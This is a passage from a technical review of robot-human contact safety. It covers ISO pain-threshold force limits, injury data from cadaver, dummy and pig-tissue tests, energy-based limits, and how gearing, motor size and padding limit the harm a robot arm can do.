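Both sets of limits use the 75th percentile of the pain-onset thresholds. Han and colleagues attribute this convention to ISO/TS 15066, and the Mainz data fit it. For the chewing muscle, the ISO limit of 110 N/cm² lies between the median peak pressure of 66 N/cm² and the 90th percentile of 182 N/cm². For the pad of the non-dominant forefinger, the limit of 270 N/cm² lies between the median of 185 N/cm² and the 90th percentile of 341 N/cm².

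About three quarters of the group already feel pain at the limit, because 75% have a pain threshold at or below it. The convention is easy to misread as meaning that three quarters will feel no pain.

The Fraunhofer team fitted a curve to the thresholds at each site. It gives the force F_q at which a share q of the group feels pain:

F_q = exp(β₀)·[q/(1 − q)]^α

When q is one half, the bracket equals 1, so exp(β₀) is the median. The number α describes how much people differ, and a larger α means a wider spread. For blunt pinching of the forehead, β₀ is 4.10 and α is 0.53, which gives:

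- a median of exp(4.10), or about 60 N
- a 75th percentile of 60 × 3^0.53, or about 107 N
- a 5th percentile of 60 × (1/19)^0.53, or about 13 N

A limit that spared 95% of this group from pain would therefore be 13 N, about an eighth of the 75th percentile, and the permitted speed would fall in the same proportion. The estimates are also uncertain, since only 19 people took part in this test and the 95% confidence interval for the 75th percentile runs from 59 N to 211 N.

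The same formula, solved for q, gives the share of people who feel pain at a given force F:

q = 1/[1 + (exp(β₀)/F)^(1/α)]

At ISO's pinching limits, this is about 73% for the back of the hand and 81% for the forehead. It rises to 93% for the thigh and more than 99% for the shoulder joint, assuming a group that is 70% male. The ISO force limits therefore match the 75th percentile in some regions and greatly exceed it in others.

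Most of the spread comes from real differences between people. When Lucas and colleagues repeated a measurement on the same person under the same conditions, the results typically varied by about 14%. Muttray and colleagues also traced most of the variation in their data to differences between the volunteers.

### Replacing the factor of two

Behrens and Pliske hypothesized that people tolerate more force the shorter the contact lasts. The Fraunhofer results support this, but the ratio of impact to pinching thresholds varies widely between body sites, from 1.1 to 2.7 for force and from 1.4 to 5.6 for pressure. In the team's proposed limits, the pressure allowed on the palm rises from 60 N/cm² in pinching to 280 N/cm² in an impact, while the force allowed on the deltoid muscle, at the top of the arm, rises only from 100 N to 110 N.

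A single factor of two can therefore set the impact limit too high or too low. For the deltoid, ISO doubles 150 N to 300 N, nearly three times the Fraunhofer impact limit. For the pad of the forefinger, it doubles 140 N to 280 N, which is below the Fraunhofer limit of 390 N.

The Fraunhofer team's measurements are harder to compare with ISO's transient limits because those limits apply to free contact, whereas the team strapped each body part in place so that the pendulum would hit the right spot. The team argued that the pendulum's own recoil made the impact comparable to free contact, although reproducing free contact exactly would have required matching the pendulum's mass to that of the body part.

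The 2024 Korean trial left the body part free to move. A pendulum of about 13 kg struck the deltoid and thigh of 37 men aged 19 to 32, with the speed increasing from 0.8 m/s until they felt pain or it reached 2 m/s. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds* puts the 75th percentiles of the pain thresholds between the Fraunhofer and ISO limits. The Korean trial also used larger contact surfaces, so the strapping may explain only part of the difference. A wedge with a rounded edge generally caused pain at a lower force than a cylinder with a radius of 40 mm. The paper concludes that one force value per body site may not be enough for robots of different shapes.

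### Who was tested and who was not

The volunteers in all these studies were healthy adults, almost all of working age. The Fraunhofer project rejected applicants above employable age in Germany, and its doctors excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results. The three larger Korean trials tested only men, most in their twenties. The 2022 trial also excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure or asthma, among other conditions. Muttray and colleagues warn that their results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

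None of the studies tested children, and the evidence on older people is mixed. Muttray and colleagues found that age made little difference between 18 and 66, while in the trial by Park and colleagues, men under 30 had lower thresholds than older men. Lucas and colleagues cite research in which older people were more sensitive. *Age and Gender as Factors of Pressure Sensitivity of Pain-Free Persons* describes earlier findings of the same effect, though its size varied substantially between them. Household robots will be used around both children and older people, but an engineer can't work out a limit for a small child or an 80-year-old by extending the trend from working adults.

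Sex has a clearer effect. In Mainz, women's thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's overall. The difference was largest, around 40%, at the deltoid and the breastbone, and on the back of the hand it was too small to rule out chance. The Fraunhofer team therefore included sex in its curves and calculated its limits for a workforce that is 70% male. At the proposed pinching limit of 80 N on the breastbone, the curves predict that about 61% of men and 93% of women would feel pain.

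The Mainz team also left out the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, and the female breast because it is especially sensitive to pain. It left out the feet because factory workers wear safety shoes, but people at home often don't. The Fraunhofer team lacked limits for the neck muscle, so it multiplied its limits for the temple by 1.2, the ratio between the two sites in the Mainz data.

Even where measurements exist, each one covers only a small spot. The Fraunhofer team notes that pain thresholds can vary considerably within a few centimetres and considers its limits valid only for the points it tested, so applying them to a whole shoulder or thigh is an extrapolation.

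### Pain as the criterion

Engineers measure pain even though they mainly want to prevent injury. Park and colleagues explain that accurate data on mild injuries are lacking, partly because it is ethically difficult to injure volunteers. They also assume that pain begins at a lower load than injury. If so, a limit based on pain should prevent both. The Fraunhofer tests support this assumption, since none of the volunteers suffered even a slight injury.

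The Mainz results were less clear-cut. Among 12,047 measurements, the team found 16 small bruises on the pelvis, thigh or calf of ten people, mostly women. All the bruises healed. One appeared on the pelvis after presses of only 14 N and 19 N. No bruise appeared after the first press at a site, so Muttray and colleagues still regard the pain threshold as safe for healthy people. But the bruises suggest some caution about a robot that repeatedly bumps into the same spot.

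Pain is subjective, and the studies asked volunteers to report different degrees of it. In Mainz, volunteers stopped the machine at the first noticeable pain. Park and colleagues set the threshold at 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, which they described as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. Lucas and colleagues used level 1 on their scale. These different instructions may explain some of the disagreement between the studies.

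Others object that pain limits make robots needlessly slow. The Fraunhofer team cites early studies in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the force that first caused pain. In the two-mass model, a limit based on bruising or swelling would allow three times the speed, but also nine times the energy. There is still little evidence for the factor of three. DGUV's *Pain threshold map of the human body*, the preparatory project for the Mainz study, assumed that pain thresholds generally lie close to the onset of injury.

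Han and colleagues propose basing the limits instead on the most pain a person can bear. In their 2022 trial, they kept increasing the load after pain began, until the volunteer could no longer stand it. A few men had minor bruising afterwards and some sites remained tender when pressed, but the trial's medical specialist said nobody needed hospital treatment. The researchers conclude that such limits would make robots more productive at relatively little extra risk.

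Their own measurements weaken the complaint that the current force limits are too strict. At 27 of the 29 sites, the ISO limit lies between the 75th percentile of the force at which the men first felt pain and the 75th percentile of the most force they could bear. At the shoulder joint, these values are 45 N and 255 N, and the ISO limit is 210 N. The men were all healthy and in their twenties. In Mainz, women's pain-onset threshold at the shoulder was 29% lower than men's. If the most force women can bear is lower by the same proportion, its 75th percentile would be about 180 N, below the ISO limit.

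## What is known about actual injury: skin damage, bruising and fracture

The pain measurements stop when a volunteer reports pain, so they don't show how much more load it takes to cut the skin or break a bone. Researchers mostly have to study those injuries without living volunteers, by dropping cadaver heads, hitting crash-test dummies, loading pieces of animal tissue and reconstructing accidents.

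Cadavers, dummies and accident records work best for studying severe injuries. Zanella and colleagues point out that they don't reliably show where minor damage begins in a living person. Dead tissue doesn't clearly show a bruise, for example, and car accidents happen at much higher speeds than robot collisions. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues, 2024) lists the data available for the human hand. Nine of its sources deal with the onset of pain, two with fractures and only one with bruised skin.

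### Crash tests and the Head Injury Criterion

Robot researchers first borrowed their methods from the car industry. In *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007) tested a German Aerospace Center (DLR) robot arm at the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC. The arm, which weighed 14 kg and had a reflected mass of about 4 kg in the chosen posture, struck a standard frontal-crash dummy at up to 2 m/s. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) gives a fuller account.

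Car makers judge blows to the head by the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which depends only on how the head accelerates:

HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁)·[1/(t₂ − t₁)·∫a dt]^2.5 }

Here a is the head's acceleration in multiples of g, the acceleration due to gravity, and the integral runs from t₁ to t₂, so the square bracket is the average acceleration over that interval. Engineers use the interval that gives the highest value, up to 36 milliseconds long in the version used for these robots. The power of 2.5 makes a short, violent jolt count for more than a long, gentle push. It also magnifies mistakes in the acceleration, and two pioneering robotics papers from 2004 used m/s² instead of g, which inflates the result about 300 times.

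With the right units, every injury measure for the DLR arm on the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the best band on the European rating scale for new cars. In tests that followed, the arm hit a volunteer at up to 2.7 m/s on the chest, abdomen and shoulder and up to 1.5 m/s on the head. He was not injured, even though the arm was commanded to keep moving after contact.

In further tests, three industrial robots struck a simplified dummy head. The largest robot weighed 2,350 kg and had a reflected mass of 1,870 kg. At 2 m/s, the estimated probability of serious injury was at most about 0.15% for any robot. When the largest struck at 3.7 m/s, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) reached 246 and the estimated probability rose to 3.6%.

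Mass made little difference because the force on a free head levels off as the robot gets heavier, just as it does for a free hand in the two-mass model. A reflected mass of 17 kg produces 90% of the force that an infinitely heavy robot would. Haddadin and colleagues compare being hit by such a robot at 2 m/s to running into a wall at a fast walking pace.

The HIC can be low while the face is badly hurt, so this result does not show that a two-tonne robot is harmless at 2 m/s. DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) describes the HIC as unsuitable for robotics because no robot exceeds its critical values. The criterion came from crashes at car speeds, where engineers mainly need to separate life-threatening injuries from the rest. The robots in these tests produced forces of several kilonewtons, enough to break facial bones, and Haddadin points out in *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical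 Human-Robot Interaction* that such fractures can occur at typical robot speeds.

Two further gaps matter for a robot in a kitchen. A head trapped against a wall hardly accelerates, so its HIC would stay low however hard the robot squeezed. The first crash tests also left out sharp edges. *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics* (Park, Haddadin and colleagues, 2011) notes that safety criteria based on impact force and head acceleration miss bruises and cuts.

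### Fracture energies for the skull and face

Breaking a skull takes far more energy than a light arm carries. In the cadaver drop tests that Haddadin and colleagues cite, skulls usually did not fracture below 50 J. Simple linear fractures or somewhat worse injuries appeared between 50 and 100 J, complicated fractures between 100 and 200 J, and damaged blood vessels above 200 J. Another study found forehead fractures at 37 J. The dish-stacking arm has 4 J of kinetic energy at 1.4 m/s.

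The researchers' own contact model predicted that an impact of only 10 J would fracture the forehead. They attributed the difference to their cautious assumptions, since the model used the highest bone stiffness in the literature and ignored the slow rise in force at the start of a real impact. Contact area also matters. Foreheads have fractured at 2 to 3 kN when the contact area was small, whereas the model gave 4.4 kN for the 10 J impact.

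Zanella and colleagues describe experiments that measured the skull's energy-to-failure directly. The experimenters loaded pieces of bone until they broke, then took the area under the stress-strain curve, which gives the energy absorbed per unit of volume. This energy varied less with loading speed than the peak force and breaking stress did. For parts of the neck, researchers approximated the energy as half the peak force times the displacement at failure, which assumes that the tissue behaves like a linear spring. Others divided the energy that infant skull specimens absorbed before breaking by the specimens' volume.

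These results are a good argument for energy as a measure, but an engineer can't apply a skull value to the whole head. In the DLR simulations, a heavy robot moving at only 0.5 to 1 m/s could break any of the facial and cranial bones studied except the forehead. For a head of about 4 kg, the two-mass model gives a transferred energy of 0.5 to 2 J at those speeds, a small fraction of the 37 J for the forehead. The simulations were deliberately pessimistic, by about a factor of two according to Haddadin and colleagues, but this explains only a little of the gap. Haddadin and colleagues also regard 2 m/s as a major fracture risk for the upper jaw, even with a light robot.

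### Drop tests on clamped tissue

Researchers have studied milder injuries by applying smaller loads to animal tissue. In *On Making Robots Understand Safety*, Haddadin, Haddadin and colleagues (2012) used drop tests on pig tissue to relate the mass, speed and shape of a striking object to the damage it caused. For each shape, an engineer who knows the arm's reflected mass can use the results to find the speed at which a given injury begins, without knowing the tissue's stiffness or measuring the force. Thumm and colleagues credit this work with the first direct use of an injury database to set a robot's speed.

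Kirschner and colleagues extended the method to the hand, the body part that most often touches a collaborative robot. They used pig dew claws, the small toes at the back of the foot, as substitutes for fingers, and chicken drumsticks for comparison. Each specimen lay on a rigid table while a weight of 0.5 to 8 kg fell on it at 0.2 to 2 m/s. They ran 351 impacts on 117 dew claws and 117 on 39 drumsticks.

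The weight ended in one of three aluminium shapes:

- a wedge, with two faces meeting at 90° along a line
- the corner of a tetrahedron, which the papers call an "edge"
- the rim of a sheet 1.5 mm thick, about the thickness of a circuit board

Most impacts on the pig claws left an imprint or cut the skin. The corner also injured muscle at speeds above 1 m/s, even with a mass of 0.6 kg, and the sheet damaged bone above 1 m/s with a mass of 2.6 kg. The force at which cuts occurred depended heavily on the shape and the animal. For the corner, it averaged 496 N in pig and 78 N in chicken. For the wedge, the averages were 1,279 N and 93 N.

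Neither animal is a close match for a human finger. Pig skin can be up to 6 mm thick, compared with about 2.3 mm on the back of a human hand, and the slaughterhouse's heat treatment toughens it. Chicken skin is thinner than human skin, and chicken bones are hollow. The pig bones seem more realistic. The sheet damaged them at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 N, and in an earlier study most human cadaver fingers clamped in a car window broke between 1,011 and 2,129 N, although the lowest outlier broke at 291 N.

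The best-known conclusion from the clamped tests comes from Thumm and colleagues, who did not run them. They read the tests as showing that the ISO limits are too high to prevent skin damage from sharp or edged objects. They set energy limits of 0.02 J for the corner (the edge limit mentioned earlier), 0.05 J for the wedge and 0.11 J for the sheet. For a 4 kg arm, the wedge and sheet limits correspond to about 0.16 and 0.23 m/s, so all three shapes require speeds below the 0.25 m/s of the standard's reduced-speed mode.

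This doesn't make the ISO limits wrong for their intended use, which is contact with blunt surfaces over an area of at least about 1 cm². The standards advise integrators to avoid edges and corners. The pressure limit might even be strict enough for a corner if someone could apply it properly. On the back of the hand, the transient limit is 380 N/cm², which allows less than 4 N on one square millimetre. But the pressure under a corner is hard to measure, and an engineer who checks only force or energy will miss the danger.

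Kirschner and colleagues also tested their data on a real robot. It pushed a screwdriver at 0.1 m/s, and the edge of an electronics board at 0.2 m/s, into pig claws tied to a wall. Of 29 successful hits on bone, 21 left an imprint and none broke the skin or injured muscle or bone. With both objects, the arm's kinetic energy in the direction of contact was below 0.04 J.

It is unclear how much faster such a robot could go. According to the paper, clamped contact with these shapes is feasible below 0.5 m/s, and sometimes up to 1 m/s, depending on the mass. In a later paper, the same group writes that speeds of 0.25 m/s and above easily caused cuts in these tests. Each condition had only three repeats, too few for statistical analysis, so the lower figure seems wiser to use.

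### Free and glancing contact

A hand that can move away should tolerate more. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* with two pendulums. One carried a pig's dew claw or the middle of its foot and had an effective mass of 2.6 or 6.4 kg, to represent a hand with part or all of the arm behind it. The other, representing a robot of about 3 to 9 kg, struck it with the same three shapes at up to 2 m/s.

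Speed made the biggest difference across 720 impacts. With the heavier arm, the corner cut the skin in 63% of impacts across the full range of speeds, 32% of those up to 1 m/s and 17% of those up to 0.5 m/s. The wedge and the sheet caused no cuts up to 0.5 m/s. Nineteen impacts damaged tendon or bone, all of them at higher speeds. The wedge and the sheet generally did less damage to the middle of the foot, which resembles the back of a hand, than to the claws.

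A free hand tolerates more than a clamped one, but accounts differ on how much more. Thumm and colleagues summarise the pendulum study by Kirschner and colleagues as showing that critical skin injuries occur at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher than in clamped contact. Kirschner and colleagues say only that the masses and speeds that cause injury are more than double those in clamped contact. They also advise against comparing the forces in their two studies, because the sensors had different ranges and sampling rates.

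The energies that Thumm and colleagues derive from the two studies suggest a factor between these claims. Their energy limits for the hand are 8 to 40 times higher in free contact than in clamped contact. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the same arm could move about 3 to 6 times as fast in free contact. The two-mass model predicts a smaller factor, 1.5 to 2.1, for robots of 3 to 9 kg hitting a free arm of 2.6 kg. Allowing twenty times the speed would be risky as a general rule, though it may be right for some combination of mass and shape.

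The group extended its tests to contacts that slide along the skin in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, February 2026). It ran 1,080 impacts on pig front feet with the same three shapes, at 1 to 2 m/s and at angles of 45° and 70°, where 90° would be head-on. The impacts caused 107 cuts, 50 abrasions and 7 tendon injuries. These injuries occurred in 11% of impacts at 45° and 19% at 70°, a statistically significant difference. Head-on contact was worse still, so limits set for it also cover glancing blows to a free hand.

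The paper also re-evaluates the earlier pig data and expresses all results as energy, which a robot's controller can limit directly. The table compares, in joules, the paper's new thresholds for glancing contact with the values that Thumm and colleagues use.

| Shape | Clamped hand | Free hand, head-on | Free upper arm, head-on | Free hand, glancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
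| Sheet | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.68 |
| Blunt (ISO) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.5 | no value |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. In the glancing tests, the lightest pendulum at the lowest speed had about 0.7 J, so the corner's threshold of 0.78 J is close to the lowest energy tested, and the paper recommends gentler tests. Its thresholds are 5th percentiles, so some injuries may still occur below them. The wedge has a lower limit than the sheet in clamped contact but a much higher one on a free hand, which may reflect the small number of repeats. Kirschner and colleagues assume that human thresholds will be no higher than these, because pig tissue is robust.

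In the bottom row, the energy limit for contact with a free hand is four times as high for a metal wedge as for a blunt surface. The blunt limit is based on pain, and the wedge limit on visible skin damage. The blunt limit also covers only the energy that enters the tissue, while the wedge limit counts all the kinetic energy of the moving mass, much of which remains kinetic when the hand recoils. A controller that used these limits directly would let a robot move faster after picking up a sharper object.

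### Bruising and children

Neither the pain studies nor the tests on dead tissue adequately cover bruising. Kirschner and colleagues could not tell whether the imprints they saw would have become bruises in a living person, and say further tests on living subjects are necessary. Their overview includes several relevant studies from Japan. Sugiura and colleagues tested how much impact living tissue tolerates before it bruises, and Fujikawa and colleagues developed a rabbit model of skin injuries to human fingers.

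Fujikawa and colleagues had earlier used car-accident data to estimate how collisions with mobile robots could injure children. Their estimates cover head, neck and chest injuries, which are relevant to a robot that could run a child over, but are of little use for predicting injuries from a gripper closing on a child's hand.

### Energy as a single measure

Energy is an attractive quantity for a backstop to limit because the robot can cap it without knowing the stiffness of the tissue, and because energy-to-failure was the more consistent measure in the skull experiments. In the glancing tests, force showed no interpretable pattern across the injuries, possibly because the contacts were so short. The sensor took only 300 readings a second, or about one every 3 milliseconds, so it could easily have missed the peak force.

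Energy alone does not account for how concentrated the load is. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle with a foam ball that delivers the same energy. The needle exerts a pressure above 1,000 N/cm² and causes sharp pain, while the ball exerts less than 50 N/cm² and causes dull pain or none.

The pig data show the same effect with less extreme shapes. At 70°, the lowest energy that broke the skin was 0.78 J, yet half of the impacts that didn't break it had more than 4.71 J. More energy caused more severe injuries on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that the energy of a single impact is a poor guide to injury unless one also knows the shape. Kirschner and colleagues therefore warn that their thresholds hold only for a comparable contact surface, because tissue injury depends on the density of the energy.

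Zanella and colleagues describe work in which head injuries got worse as the rate of energy transfer rose. They also describe a related measure, Head Impact Power, which uses the probability of concussion to estimate the least power that causes injury.

Energy is probably the best quantity to limit in the robot, but the safe limit depends on the shape of the contact surface, the body part and whether that part is clamped. Across the three sharp shapes in the table, the limits for the hand range from 0.02 to 2.68 J, a factor of 134. If a designer limits an arm to 0.49 J because its housing is blunt, and the learned policy then makes the arm pick up something with a corner, a clamped hand could receive about 25 times the energy that Thumm and colleagues allow for that shape.

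### Pain or injury as the criterion

The best reason to use pain limits is still that researchers can measure pain in living people and pain normally begins before injury. Zanella and colleagues therefore consider such limits a reasonable conservative choice.

The best reason to base limits on injury is that injury is the harm people want to prevent. Injury limits also vary less from person to person, because they depend on when tissue fails rather than when someone presses a button to report pain. They would also let robots work faster. In 2009, Haddadin and colleagues argued that the 2006 edition of ISO 10218, which limited robots to 0.25 m/s, 80 W or 150 N, was more than ten times too strict in both force and speed.

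The ISO energy limit for the face is 0.11 J. The forehead breaks at about 37 J or more, but estimates for other facial bones begin at around 0.5 J, so raising the limit tenfold would put it inside that range. This weakens the case for relaxing the limits for the face. The pain studies behind the standard used flat or rounded probes, so injury data from pigs and chickens are the only direct guide to what a sharp corner does to a hand.

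Current standards don't accept even a paper cut. Kirschner and colleagues suggest this could change if the robotics community came to tolerate rare injuries that are superficial and reversible. Such a rule seems to suit a backstop, which matters only after other protections have failed. But applying it would require an estimate of how often the robot will hit someone, which is hard to produce for a learned policy. Without that estimate, pain limits are the safer default for blunt contact.

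## Limits built into the robot: mass, gearing, motor size and padding

The hardest limits for a policy to break come from the robot's parts. If a policy commands more torque than a motor can produce, the arm will not push any harder, and a software update cannot add mass to a light link. These limits still hold when the cameras, the controller and the safety filter have all failed.

### How gears make a light arm heavy

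Small electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, so most robot joints have a gearbox between the motor and the link. A gearbox with ratio N gives the joint about N times the motor's torque and one Nth of its speed. The rotor, the spinning part of the motor, therefore turns N times as fast as the joint. If the rotor has inertia J and the joint turns at speed ω, the rotor's kinetic energy is

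½·J·(N·ω)² = ½·(J·N²)·ω²

To someone pushing on the arm, the rotor's inertia J therefore feels N² times as large as it is. At a distance r from the joint, it acts like an extra mass of J·N²/r². *Design and Evaluation of a Compliant Quasi Direct Drive End-effector* (2024) uses the same formula for a belt-driven ultrasound probe, where r is the radius of the pulley.

In the low-inertia robot that *AthenaZero* describes, each shoulder motor has a rotor inertia of about 0.00025 kg·m² and a 5:1 gearbox. Half a metre from the joint, the rotor adds 25 g of reflected mass. Through a 100:1 gearbox, the same rotor would add 10 kg, although the arm's actual weight would hardly change. The paper also calculates reflected mass for commercial arms, and including the rotors more than doubles it in those with gear ratios of 80:1 or more.

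That example exaggerates the benefit of low gearing, because a designer who needs only a certain torque at the joint would pair the 100:1 gearbox with a much smaller motor. According to MIT's *Optimal Actuator Design*, a motor's torque grows with the square of its radius, while its mass grows in proportion to the radius. Doubling the radius and halving the motor's length therefore keeps the mass the same, doubles the torque and quadruples the rotor's inertia. Half the gear ratio then produces the same joint torque, and it divides the reflected inertia by four, which exactly cancels the increase. *AthenaZero* acknowledges this, and attributes the practical advantage of low gearing to the mass, inertia and friction that gears themselves add.

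A small geared motor can have more or less reflected inertia than a larger gearless one. *Reacting to Contact* (2022) lists a geared motor with a rotor less than 5 mm across and a ratio of 88:1. Its reflected inertia is six times that of a gearless motor with a 41 mm rotor, but about a fifth lower than that of a gearless motor with a 48 mm rotor.

### Moving the motors and adding springs

Motors also add mass to the arm that carries them, so mounting them closer to the body helps. AthenaZero drives its elbow through a belt, keeps the wrist motors at the elbow and pulls the fingers with cables from motors in the torso. The arm weighs 6 kg beyond the shoulder, compared with 11 kg for a Franka Research 3, a common research arm.

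AthenaZero's developers let a 1 kg pendulum strike the wrists of their arm and a Franka arm at about 1.2 m/s. They calculated a reflected mass of 0.83 kg for AthenaZero and 3.3 kg for the Franka from the motion that followed. The peak force was 124 N for AthenaZero and 208 N for the Franka. The pendulum bounced back from the Franka but kept moving forward after hitting AthenaZero. In the two-mass model, the difference in mass alone would lower the peak force by about 23%. The measured force was 40% lower, so AthenaZero's surface or joints may also have been softer.

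Low gearing reduces reflected mass along the whole arm, which matters if a policy might hit someone with an elbow. In the posture its developers analysed, AthenaZero's upper arm had about the same reflected mass as the far end of a highly geared arm.

Another approach is to keep the gearbox and put a spring between it and the link. During a short impact, the link can give way before the spring pulls the rotor along, so the person feels mostly the link's own mass. But the spring also limits how quickly the controller can change the force at the robot's hand.

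A controller can make a robot behave as if it had less inertia by measuring the contact force and moving the motors to yield to it. *AthenaZero* cites work in which this method reduced the apparent inertia of the motors by a factor of about four to six. But like other reactions to contact, it happens too late to soften the initial impact.

### What a motor cannot do

A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply. The faster it turns, the less voltage remains to drive current through it, until it can't accelerate any further. Torque depends on current, which the power supply and the motor's electronics limit. Each joint's motor can therefore drive it only up to a certain speed and torque, whatever the policy commands.

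Lightbot 0, a 90 cm research humanoid, has unusually weak motors. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) lists a torque of 15 N·m and a speed of 9.42 rad/s for its arm joints. If the arm is 0.3 m long, the shoulder alone can move the hand at 9.42 × 0.3 = 2.8 m/s, and an elbow halfway along could add another 1.4 m/s. At that length, the shoulder can push with 15/0.3 = 50 N at the hand, well below the ISO limit of 140 N for sustained pressing on a person's hand.

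Weak motors limit how hard a robot presses better than they limit how hard it hits. At 2.8 m/s, the two-mass model gives about 770 N on a person's clamped hand, and the arm would have to slow to 1.0 m/s to stay within 280 N. The arm can reach full speed in a swing of only about 15 degrees, because the robot's moving hand has 4 J of kinetic energy and a steady torque of 15 N·m supplies that over this angle, ignoring gravity.

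The 50 N figure applies only at the end of the arm. Three centimetres from the elbow's axis, where the forearm folds against the upper arm, the same torque produces 500 N. Designers have to cover such gaps or make them wide enough for a finger.

Low mass gives little protection if the robot's top speed is high. AthenaZero's shoulder joints can turn at 66 rad/s, and the robot has thrown a tennis ball at 30.8 m/s. A reflected mass of 0.83 kg moving at 30 m/s has about 370 J of kinetic energy, ten times the energy at which foreheads have fractured in tests.

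A robot's published torque limit may also be lower than the torque its motors can produce. AthenaZero's motors can take 130 A, but the electronics the team bought restrict them to 70 A. Electronics that allowed more current would raise the robot's torque without any change to the motors. A motor's speed limit applies only to motion the motor drives, so a heavy arm falling under gravity can exceed it.

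### Padding in the contact model

A soft cover acts as a second spring between the robot and the tissue. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, add it to the two-mass model. If the pad has stiffness k_s and can compress by a distance d_s, it holds ½·k_s·d_s² when flat, and the tissue has to absorb only the rest:

½·μ·v² = F²/(2k) + ½·k_s·d_s²

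The example pad has a stiffness of 3 N/mm and compresses by 16 mm, so it can store up to 0.38 J. On the dish-stacking arm, which has a reflected mass of 4 kg, the pad would raise the speed limit for a clamped hand from 0.51 to 0.67 m/s if the force limit is 280 N, and from 0.26 to 0.51 m/s if it is 140 N. Until the pad is flat, pad and tissue together are 26 times softer than the tissue alone, and the force stays below 48 N. Once the pad is flat, the force climbs as steeply as it would with a bare arm.

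Padding also spreads the load over a larger area, which lowers the pressure. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports significantly lower peak pressures in drop and impact tests when soft patches covered a humanoid's joints.

The equation leaves out the energy the motors add, and a soft pad gives them more distance over which to push. A steady push of 100 N over 16 mm adds 1.6 J, about four times what the example pad can absorb. Padding can also make the robot's own sensors detect the contact later.

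### How much padding helped on real robots

Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions with AIRSKIN, a commercial cover made of air-filled pads that can trigger a stop when the pressure inside them rises. They also tested the pads with the stop signal disconnected, to isolate the effect of the padding. When the measuring device could slide away, the padding alone lowered the peak force by about 40% on a UR10e and 45% on a KUKA LBR iiwa. Connecting the stop signal made almost no difference, which suggests that the robots couldn't stop soon enough to affect the peak.

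When the device was fixed in place, the benefit depended much more on the robot and its settings. The table gives the highest speeds, in m/s, that stayed within the ISO force limits for a hand. The three numbers in each cell are for three combinations of position and direction. The team tested speeds from 0.2 m/s upwards in steps of 0.05 m/s.

| Robot and settings | No padding | Passive padding | Padding triggers a stop |
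|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e, stricter safety settings | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 |
| UR10e, looser safety settings | 0.3, 0.25, under 0.2 | 0.3, 0.25, under 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
| UR10e, looser settings, emergency stop | as above | as above | 0.45, 0.5, 0.45 |
| KUKA iiwa, hardest stop | 0.25, under 0.2, under 0.2 | 0.35, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.35 |

Svarny and colleagues summarise the gain in safe speed on the UR10e as roughly 0.05 to 0.1 m/s. But in two of the six combinations of settings and position, neither passive padding nor the ordinary stop raised it.

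The pads reduced the UR10e's peak force much more when they triggered its emergency stop. The robot reacted about as quickly as with the ordinary stop but braked differently, which more than halved the peak force compared with no padding. This reduction depends on a working sensor and a working stop. The emergency stop also kept the robot from bouncing back, so it continued to press on the device, although with less than 140 N.

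On a KUKA Cybertech, an industrial robot of about 250 kg, even pads that triggered a stop did not limit the force enough in fast clamped contact. Above 0.3 m/s in one direction, the force exceeded 500 N, the most the measuring device could record. When the device could slide away, the force stayed below 280 N at speeds up to 0.6 m/s, even without padding.

Padding lowered the force but made the contact last longer, and the impulse up to the force peak was often the same or higher. Padding may therefore prevent a bruise without making a person less likely to lose their balance.

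### What a gentler build costs

AthenaZero missed its commanded position by an average of 3 mm with an empty hand. With a 1.8 kg load, the average error was 12 mm, because the motors had to supply the stiffness that a high-ratio gearbox provides passively. The robot also can't hold more than 2 kg at arm's length for long, because its motors overheat. Friction in the long finger cables weakens its grip.

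Padding has costs too. The cover added 1.8 kg to the UR10e, and AIRSKIN costs €9,000 to €16,000 depending on the robot.

A robot that can lift a weight can usually press on a person with a similar force. Lifting a 10 kg payload, for example, takes about 100 N. A designer therefore can't make the motors too weak to hurt anyone without also limiting the payload.

### Springs, loads and tools

Springs in a robot's joints can let its arm exceed the limits set by its motors. A joint spring of stiffness K under torque τ stores energy τ²/(2K), so at the same torque a softer spring stores more. If Lightbot's shoulder had a spring of 100 N·m/rad, a torque of 15 N·m would store 1.1 J. A slow motor could take a second to wind up the spring, which would then release its energy in about 50 milliseconds and move the 1 kg hand at 1.5 m/s while the motor stood still. If the motor were turning in the same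 direction, the two speeds would add, and the arm could exceed the motor's top speed.

Pagliarani and colleagues list stored elastic energy, reflected inertia and high speed among the reasons a robot that looks compliant can still cause harmful loads. They also point out that recoil can make a soft robot's surface move differently from the commanded motion. An energy cap for a robot with springs therefore has to count the energy in the springs as well as the kinetic energy.

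Carrying a load can also cancel the advantage of a light arm. If AthenaZero holds a 3 kg pan, the mass at its wrist rises from 0.83 kg to at least 3.83 kg, more than the empty-handed Franka's 3.3 kg, and the speed limit for a clamped hand falls by more than half. The same pan would lower the Franka's limit by only about a quarter. The pan is also hard, and the arm's padding doesn't cover it.

Limits on contact do not apply to an object once it leaves the robot's hand. AthenaZero threw a 145 g baseball accurately at 21.4 m/s, which gives the ball about 33 J of kinetic energy.

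### Two robots built for use around people

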